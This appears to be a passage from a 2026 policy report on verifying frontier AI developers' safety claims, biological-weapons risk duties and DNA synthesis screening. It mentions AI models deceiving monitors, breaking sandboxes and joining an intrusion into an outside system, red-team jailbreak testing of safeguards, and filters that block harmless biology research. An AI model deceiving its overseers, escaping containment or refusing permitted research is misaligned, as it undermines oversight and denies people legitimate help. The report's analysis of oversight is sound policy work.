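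Ziosi and colleagues write that how to sort incident information is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The aviation rules suggest one approach, in which developers would report quickly when a model reaches an outside system or deceives its monitors, and send a periodic summary of attempts that their safeguards stopped. The European Code already requires something close to this summary when a serious incident occurs, because the company's report must include any related patterns it has detected, such as combined data on near misses.

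## How governments check what developers report

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, but it does not assign any official to check whether the developer does. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Other checks now exist or soon will, but developers can refuse several of them.

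| Means of checking | Who checks | What they may see | Compulsory for the developer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing agreements | CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | The model, plus any extra access the developer grants | No |
| EU information requests | The Commission's AI Office | Documents and written answers | Yes |
| EU model evaluations | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Up to source code and model weights | Yes |
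| Illinois audits, from 2028 | An outside auditor hired by the developer | Evidence of compliance and internal controls | Yes, for large developers |
| California's audit laws of 2026 | Auditors on a state register | Depends on the audit | Apparently not |
| White House accord | An external auditor and a board committee | Whatever the company agrees to show | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | Whatever the company agrees to show | No |
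| Whistleblowing | Employees | What they see at work | Retaliation is illegal in some cases |

### Testing by agreement

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, run their own tests on models, often before release. This gives them evidence that doesn't come from the developer's documents. But neither body can demand a model or delay a release, and the developer decides how much access to give.

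Government testers can get much more access than a customer does. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who exploited them could take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also let the British institute switch off particular safeguards in order to test the others, and the institute sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

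In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards that works for a wide range of forbidden tasks.

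Such testing can expose a weak safeguard, but officials can't learn from it whether a company follows its framework day to day or what its staff do with an unreleased model. Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary pre-release review has the same limits. It also sets no compute threshold and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers, as Crowell & Moring point out.

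### The European Commission's powers

Unlike CAISI, which has to ask for developers' cooperation, the European Commission can require it. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require information, access to a model and measures to reduce risk. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers' duties began a year earlier, and in the meantime the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. These talks remain its first choice, and it may use the new powers where talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

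The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 10 August, sets out how an evaluation works. The Commission tells the provider what access it needs and by when. It can ask for access to source code, model weights, and the machines that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can have as much access as the provider's own employees, or more.

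The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the provider might learn from the logs which weaknesses officials were looking for. Without the logs, however, the provider has less evidence if someone mishandles its model.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the provider, or with another provider, in at least the previous twelve months. The provider can object if it gives reasons. Experts without recent contracts may be hard to find, since many people who know how to test frontier models have probably worked with one of the developers.

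There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power yet. It was still building its own secure test environments in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August, which rules out the later date.

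The European Commission sent one set of questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how these companies stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model. They also asked how much access outside evaluators received, what the companies did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. The Commission sent another set, about copyright and missing summaries of training data, to more than 30 companies.

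Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports. Companies have a legal duty to answer. But if a company ignores the request, the Commission must send another request before it can impose a fine, according to Euractiv. A request must also warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company with something to hide therefore runs less immediate risk by not answering than by lying, although its silence would presumably draw attention.

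The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. It also reported that the two companies had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but that the AI Office had found these insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

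Euronews reported that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could claim that exemption for the unreleased model in the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would have more trouble claiming it for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the attack.

Another weakness of information requests is that the company under suspicion writes the answers. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and test results. The Commission could meet much of that request by using its power to evaluate models, if it has the staff and equipment.

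### Independent audits

Illinois is the first US state to require a yearly outside audit. From 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming a large frontier developer, a company must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig. The auditor assesses whether the company substantially complies with the act and examines its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted version of it and a summary of the findings.

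Lawyers disagree about how much officials will receive. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, full reports go to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General, while Greenberg Traurig writes that the company submits the summary and the redacted report. A regulator with only the redacted version would know little more than the public.

An auditor can ask for evidence that readers of the framework never see, such as the record of a decision to release a model after a bad test. But the company writes the framework, so it can make its promises vague enough to keep easily. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has some reason to be lenient, even without the kind of financial conflict the law prohibits.

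In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two California bills on AI audits. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits that can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes rules for audits and auditors but, despite its headline, no yearly audit requirement like the one in Illinois. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework". The register may also help developers in Illinois find auditors.

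### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it as a contract or a statute.

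Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific pledge earlier that month, to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and internal use, when customers and most outside testers have no access to it. The evaluator could then compare what they see with what the company says about internal use in its framework, risk summaries and incident reports. But the company grants this access and can narrow it, as OpenAI did in August when it limited the dates and subjects that METR could investigate after the Hugging Face intrusion.

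A voluntary promise can gain some legal force once a company makes it publicly. Consumer-protection laws generally prohibit businesses from making deceptive statements, so a state could sue a developer that advertised an independent evaluator and then kept that person away from the important work. The state would first have to learn of the deception, most likely from an employee.

### Employees as a source of evidence

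Employees can reveal what a company left out of a report, but SB 53 protects only those whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments narrowed this group.

Private citizens can't sue a developer for breaking SB 53's reporting rules, but a protected employee can sue over retaliation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If the employee shows that retaliation was more likely than not, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its action. The court can award the employee's legal fees, and an order to stop the retaliation stays in force while the company appeals. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier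 Artificial Intelligence* lists these provisions as a reason for companies to review their employment practices and insurance.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to give an employee who uses its anonymous channel monthly updates on the investigation, and to pass the reports to its officers and directors at least every quarter. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish yearly figures on the reports that employees make to the state. Those figures may be the first public evidence of whether anyone uses the protection.

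The EU's AI Office runs a whistleblower tool. European whistleblower law has applied to the AI Act since August 2026 and covers more people than SB 53 does, including contractors and former employees. An engineer in San Francisco could send documents to the AI Office, but would probably struggle to use European law against an American employer that retaliated.

### What redaction hides

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private. A description of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief, and the questions in a biological weapons test could teach a reader something dangerous. Published test questions also lose their value, because developers can train models to answer them.

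The same redactions can prevent an outsider from checking the conclusion. Suppose a company writes in a release report that its model stayed below the company's threshold for biological risk, but redacts the threshold, the test and the score. An outside scientist can't tell whether the model passed easily or nearly failed, or whether the test was hard enough to be meaningful. The company must usually justify its redactions, but SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to routinely compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

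Once the Commission opens formal proceedings against a provider, it can require the provider to justify every claim of confidentiality, supply a readable version without the confidential material, and briefly describe each deletion. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission may assume that the material isn't confidential. It can also publish material over the provider's objection, after giving notice and a decision explaining its reasons.

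In the same proceedings, an accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the complete file if they sign an agreement not to share it, even with their client. California could similarly let a few vetted scientists read the full frameworks and risk assessments and publish an opinion on them. The public would then have to trust those scientists instead of the developer.

### Penalties in proportion

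Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, or roughly $670,000 a minute. The last column compares each maximum fine with that revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | Equivalent in Alphabet's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | 1.5 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State Attorney General | 1.5 minutes, then 4.5 minutes |
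| Illinois SB 315 | Same as New York | State Attorney General | Same |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 11 days |

The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $10.5 billion for a company with revenue of $350 billion. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts Alphabet's maximum at more than €9 billion. California would have to prove 10,500 separate violations, at $1 million each, to fine a company $10.5 billion.

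The €15 million alternative sets the maximum fine only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3 percent of turnover is more. For a start-up with €50 million in turnover, the maximum would be 30 percent of annual turnover. SB 53's penalties, by contrast, apply only to large developers.

Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also applies the 3 percent limit to companies that refuse information or access. Lawfare gives a lower maximum for these refusals, 1 percent or €7.5 million, but those figures come from Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities.

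Actual fines usually fall far below the maximum. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. That law allows fines of up to 10 percent of turnover, but Google's fines came to less than 0.3 percent of Alphabet's turnover. For a frontier developer, an order to withdraw a model from the European market could cost more than the fine.

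No authority appears to have fined a developer under any of these four laws by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. In California, Attorney General Bonta had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, and the European Commission was still asking questions. The Commission can also close a case without finding that the company broke the law, by accepting the provider's commitments and making them binding. This would bring quick changes, but other developers would learn less about what the act requires.

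### The Carnegie study of SB 53

The Carnegie Endowment published its study of SB 53 on 10 November 2026, about a year after the law passed. Thirteen writers, advised by five other experts, wrote it as a guide to implementing the law. It goes through each component and sets out the choices officials face, but it doesn't measure how many companies complied or whether any model became safer.

Ziosi and colleagues find that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws and entering outside databases. They describe the law as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims.

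SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Cal OES receives summaries and incident reports, but unlike the European Commission, it cannot demand a model and test it. The Attorney General can sue, but normally needs some reason for suspicion first. Americans for Responsible Innovation made this criticism before the law took effect, and the Carnegie paper partly concedes it by recommending that California strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

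They also recommend that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Automated research would make checking harder, because companies might use their most important models internally for months without releasing them. Outside researchers couldn't test those models or compare their own results with a published release report.

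Eight days later, California published proposals for new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, as Varona reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). The legislature would have to pass another act to put these into law.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

The federal government acted much faster in June, without using a reporting law. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Export controls can treat giving technology to a foreigner in California much like sending it abroad.

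The directive did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. But Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying. It presumably had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models and advises developers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality.

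According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security and gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of this. It reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

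Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have had intelligence they couldn't share. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the order.

Its breadth is easier to criticise. Anthropic said that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. The company said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute made the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

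The EU's procedure is closer to that description. The Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. When the matter is urgent, it can order interim measures before opening a case, but only if it has preliminary evidence that the provider broke the AI Act. Anthropic, by contrast, lost the use of two models on the day the letter arrived, after weeks of voluntary testing with the government that sent it.

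## Duties on AI developers concerning biological weapons risk

A large frontier developer must assess whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon, describe its safeguards, and report on both. But none of the frontier laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union appears to require a developer to check who its customers are, filter what they type, or screen the biological sequences its models design. Executive Order 14110 didn't require any of these measures either.

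### Biological weapons in the legal definitions

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model gives someone expert-level help in making or releasing a biological weapon, if the possible harm reaches the law's threshold for casualties or damage. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition.

The statute, which AGORA reproduces, also has an exception for public information. A developer may disregard the risk from an answer already available in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook. The other source can't be a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too. The exception probably doesn't cover advice on a user's own failed experiment, since no public source would contain that advice.

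The EU AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of public health, safety and security, without naming any weapon. The Code of Practice is more specific and requires its signatories to consider whether a model makes biological attacks much easier to carry out or much more harmful. The Code also covers accidents and sets no minimum number of casualties.

The duties that follow are each law's general duties on frameworks and reports, applied to biology. The Code also requires safeguards that hold up when people try to get around them. Its examples include filtering prompts and answers, training a model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users, but a signatory may choose other methods.

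A voluntary safeguard can become legally binding if a large developer commits to it in its SB 53 framework. For example, a developer that promises in its framework to filter biology requests breaks the law if it switches the filter off without changing the framework.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to requiring developers to police their customers. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activities must warn, restrict or cut off that user, and report the matter. American criminal law prohibits knowingly helping an organisation to develop a biological weapon, but prosecutors would struggle to use it against a developer that doesn't know what a customer is doing.

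### The thresholds developers set for themselves

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has two levels for biology. A model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the work itself with laboratory equipment. OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent. The company called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the product could give a novice that much help.

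Anthropic uses similar levels. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, defines CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

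The company reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. In one of its tests, participants used the model on a project involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

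In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes these results and agrees with the decision, but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have triggered CB-2. This lack of disclosure is a serious weakness in a legal system that relies on companies' own thresholds. If a company decides after seeing the scores whether they are high enough, an outsider can't tell whether it applied its threshold or moved it. Companies also revise their thresholds openly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes.

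### Filters and vetted users

Anthropic releases its most capable model in two versions. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity filters. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic therefore screens both users and prompts, although no frontier AI law required it to.

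The filters are classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for dangerous subjects. When they blocked a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said the filters affected under 5 percent of sessions across all subjects and acknowledged that they would block some harmless requests.

Biologists ran into these blocks far more often than most users. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent but still barred sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, but its filters still stop most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug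 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports a small test in September that illustrates how filters can block harmless questions. Several models were asked about a laboratory method used to diagnose infections. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused to answer. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gave answers that an expert marked at 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for Anthropic's older Opus 5. The test used one harmless question and one marker, so it provides little evidence about how open-weight models handle dangerous requests. But a filter protects the public less if people can get equally good help from a model without one.

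Filters also change after release. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a set of 542 biology prompts that range from harmless questions to subjects it thinks no model should discuss, and it ran them regularly in the autumn of 2026. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models' results were stable, but in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to about 57 percent. SB 53 requires a new release report only for a new or substantially modified model. A company could probably loosen or tighten a filter without publishing one, so the existing report may describe safeguards that have since changed.

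Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its bioweapon classifiers were off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, adds that the company downgraded a February assessment. Whether such a gap breaks SB 53 depends on what the company promises in its framework. If it promises classifiers only for the public product, leaving them off for contractors would be legal.

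In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). SB 53 would not normally have required Anthropic to report this to California, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't cover a misuse attempt that the developer stops before anyone is hurt. The state may learn about such attempts only when a company chooses to announce them.

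### The laboratory trial

These rules and thresholds all assume that an AI model can make a person meaningfully more capable in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

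The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together represented the work of producing a virus, of a type used in gene therapy, from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to work out which materials they needed.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did so in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to show that AI models made people worse at the tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. With two more finishers, the AI group's rate would have been 7.8 percent, higher than the internet group's.

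Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a modest disadvantage to more than double the success rate. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main measure.

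The comparison with an internet-only group is close to the one SB 53 makes when it excludes public information. The trial therefore offers some support for developers' claims in 2025 that their models added little to what a determined person could find online, but not for the same claim about models released since.

### Why the models didn't help more

A common explanation for the trial's result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn in the lab and can't easily get from text. If tacit knowledge were the only obstacle, better chatbots would make little difference.

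*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports another obstacle. The team, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, read the participants' conversations with the models and compared them with the laboratory notebooks. They focused on a step in the cloning task that people could solve entirely on a computer, by choosing the right pieces of DNA from a stock.

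The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step, but only 29 of them had used both the right pieces and the right method. Many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56). Poor hands-on skill therefore explained fewer of the failures than it had first appeared to.

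The models had often given incorrect advice, and did worse when participants wrote poor prompts. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift. But the participants who chose correctly may also have been more capable, so the others wouldn't necessarily have reached 41 percent with better advice.

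No laboratory trial comparable to this one appears to have been published for 2026 models. This trial took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), which blames a shortage of skilled staff more than the cost. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. At that pace, a developer that waited for a full trial before classifying a model would replace the model before the trial finished. Companies therefore classify models using quicker tests and treat the uncertainty as a reason for caution.

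### Question tests

The quicker tests give much more alarming results. The Virology Capabilities Test, also from SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took. The newest models scored between 55 and 61 percent without human help, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026). Novices using AI models scored 28 percent, slightly above the experts but about half the score of the models alone.

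The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

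This estimate doesn't contradict the 1.42 from the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants tasks that can be completed on a computer by finding the correct answer. Participants in the laboratory trial also had to carry out the experimental work, and the models often gave them wrong answers. A developer that reports only question scores may therefore overstate how much a novice could do, but the mid-2025 trial probably understates it for current models.

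The laws don't say which kind of evidence a developer must use. One company could rely on the trial and another on the question tests, and they could reach opposite conclusions about similar models without either company breaking SB 53.

### Specialised biological models

Biological design tools add to the risk from general-purpose chatbots. These tools are models that learn from DNA or protein data and propose new sequences. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working bacteriophages that killed *E. coli* bacteria.

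Evo 2 probably falls outside the state laws because it isn't a general-purpose model, and the lower threshold for biological models ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data as a precaution. No frontier law required this, and none would require a successor's developers to do the same or to tell anyone if they didn't.

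Life-sciences models from frontier developers, such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, released in April 2026, are harder to classify. If a company builds such a model by fine-tuning one of its frontier models, the original training run counts towards the new model's total, which could easily pass 10²⁶ operations. The company might still argue that the model is too specialised to be a foundation model. That argument would be weak for a model that can still write essays and computer code, and stronger for one that produces only biological sequences.

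Extending the laws to design tools would bring in universities and small laboratories, which the revenue and compute tests are meant to exclude. It would also require a different kind of test, because these tools mostly extend what a trained biologist can design rather than giving a novice step-by-step help. That is closer to the danger Anthropic describes in CB-2 than to the one in CB-1.

Britain is funding work on biological weapons risk rather than imposing a duty on AI developers. Its AI Biosecurity Lab, set up in autumn 2026, has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to provide trusted access to Gemini and its specialised science models.

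### The July 2026 policy on life-sciences research

In July 2026 the White House issued a policy that stops federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which alters a biological agent in ways that make it more dangerous. The policy carries out a May 2025 order that also told agencies to revise or replace the DNA screening framework. A month before the policy came out, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory.

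The policy does not prohibit purely computational research "unless it involves an entity of concern", even when the researcher uses a model to design new forms of biological agents, according to the text quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that meets the policy's definition, including an agent that came from computational work.

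This protects much useful research, such as predicting how a virus might evolve so that vaccine makers can prepare. But others could copy and use a dangerous design, and a funding condition on laboratory work cannot stop the design from spreading once the file is public.

The policy's only provision on AI directs the White House science office to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. It does not require AI developers to test models, restrict access or report results. Like the November policy on DNA orders, it does not cover privately funded research.

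## How DNA synthesis orders are screened, and how well it works

A genetic sequence on a computer can't infect anyone until someone turns it into physical DNA or RNA, so a supplier can stop a dangerous design by refusing the order. *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Federal Register, 2023), the US health department's advice to suppliers, explains that because of synthesis, people no longer have to obtain a dangerous organism before they can work with its genes.

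In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. The order drew considerable attention to screening, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a report by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American non-profit. In 2009 five major suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common way to screen orders and customers.

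Screening is only one barrier. A piece of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless by itself, and doing anything dangerous with it takes skill. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that there are also many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch (reported in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a *Science* article).

### One order from submission to shipment

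Suppose a university scientist wants a 1,200-nucleotide gene for a diagnostic test. The gene comes from a bacterium on the government's list of regulated pathogens, but it encodes an ordinary metabolic enzyme that plays no part in disease.

A customer first opens an account with a supplier and gives their name, institution, address, phone number and email. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), which draws on workshops EBRC held for NIST, recommends that suppliers verify every customer's identity. Large suppliers have to automate this, for example by checking that the delivery address matches the institution. EBRC also recommends asking customers whether their order contains a sequence of concern.

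The scientist then submits her sequence, and the supplier's software compares it with a database of pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that suppliers compare both the DNA and the protein it encodes. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so comparing DNA alone could miss a match. If the software finds nothing above its threshold, the supplier can start production.

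This order triggers a flag, so a specialist at the supplier looks at what the gene does. The specialist may recognise a harmless enzyme and approve the order without contacting the customer. Otherwise, the supplier asks the customer about her institution and project. EBRC found that customers' answers vary widely in detail and quality. Jason Gammack, who runs the American supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers sometimes have to make subjective judgements about whether a customer has a legitimate reason for the order.

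EBRC advises suppliers to refuse an order if they can't establish that the customer is legitimate, and to report highly suspicious orders to the FBI, which has local coordinators for weapons of mass destruction. In practice, suppliers differ widely in what they report. Under the November 2026 federal policy, the screening service will also send flagged orders directly to federal authorities, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The FBI could therefore receive a report about our scientist's harmless enzyme, depending on the procedures NIST writes.

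The supplier keeps a record of the customer and the order for at least three years under the earlier federal framework and eight under the new policy. Investigators may need these records after an attack. Suppliers can also use them to notice when one customer has ordered parts of a dangerous sequence at different times.

### Resemblance and false alarms

The enzyme order triggered a flag because of where the gene came from. Under the "best match" method in the 2024 federal framework, software looks for the known sequence closest to the one ordered. If that sequence belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, the order contains a sequence of concern, unless the same sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism.

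This rule is easy to apply, and EBRC considers a list of regulated organisms probably sufficient for viruses. The rule works less well for bacteria, fungi and other organisms with large genomes. Most of their genes have routine functions such as metabolism, so most sequences from regulated organisms other than viruses pose no hazard. Many sequences from unregulated organisms can cause significant harm, but the rule does not cover them.

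Suppliers can reduce false alarms by keeping a list of exempt sequences that have no known link to disease or toxicity, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes. But software makers disagree about whether to presume that a sequence from a regulated organism is harmless or harmful until someone shows otherwise. One supplier may therefore ship our scientist's gene immediately, while another holds it for review.

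*Beyond sequence similarity* describes screening as a rule-out test, meant to establish with high confidence that a sequence poses no biosecurity risk. Best-match screening can't do that because it can only rule out a close resemblance to sequences already in the database.

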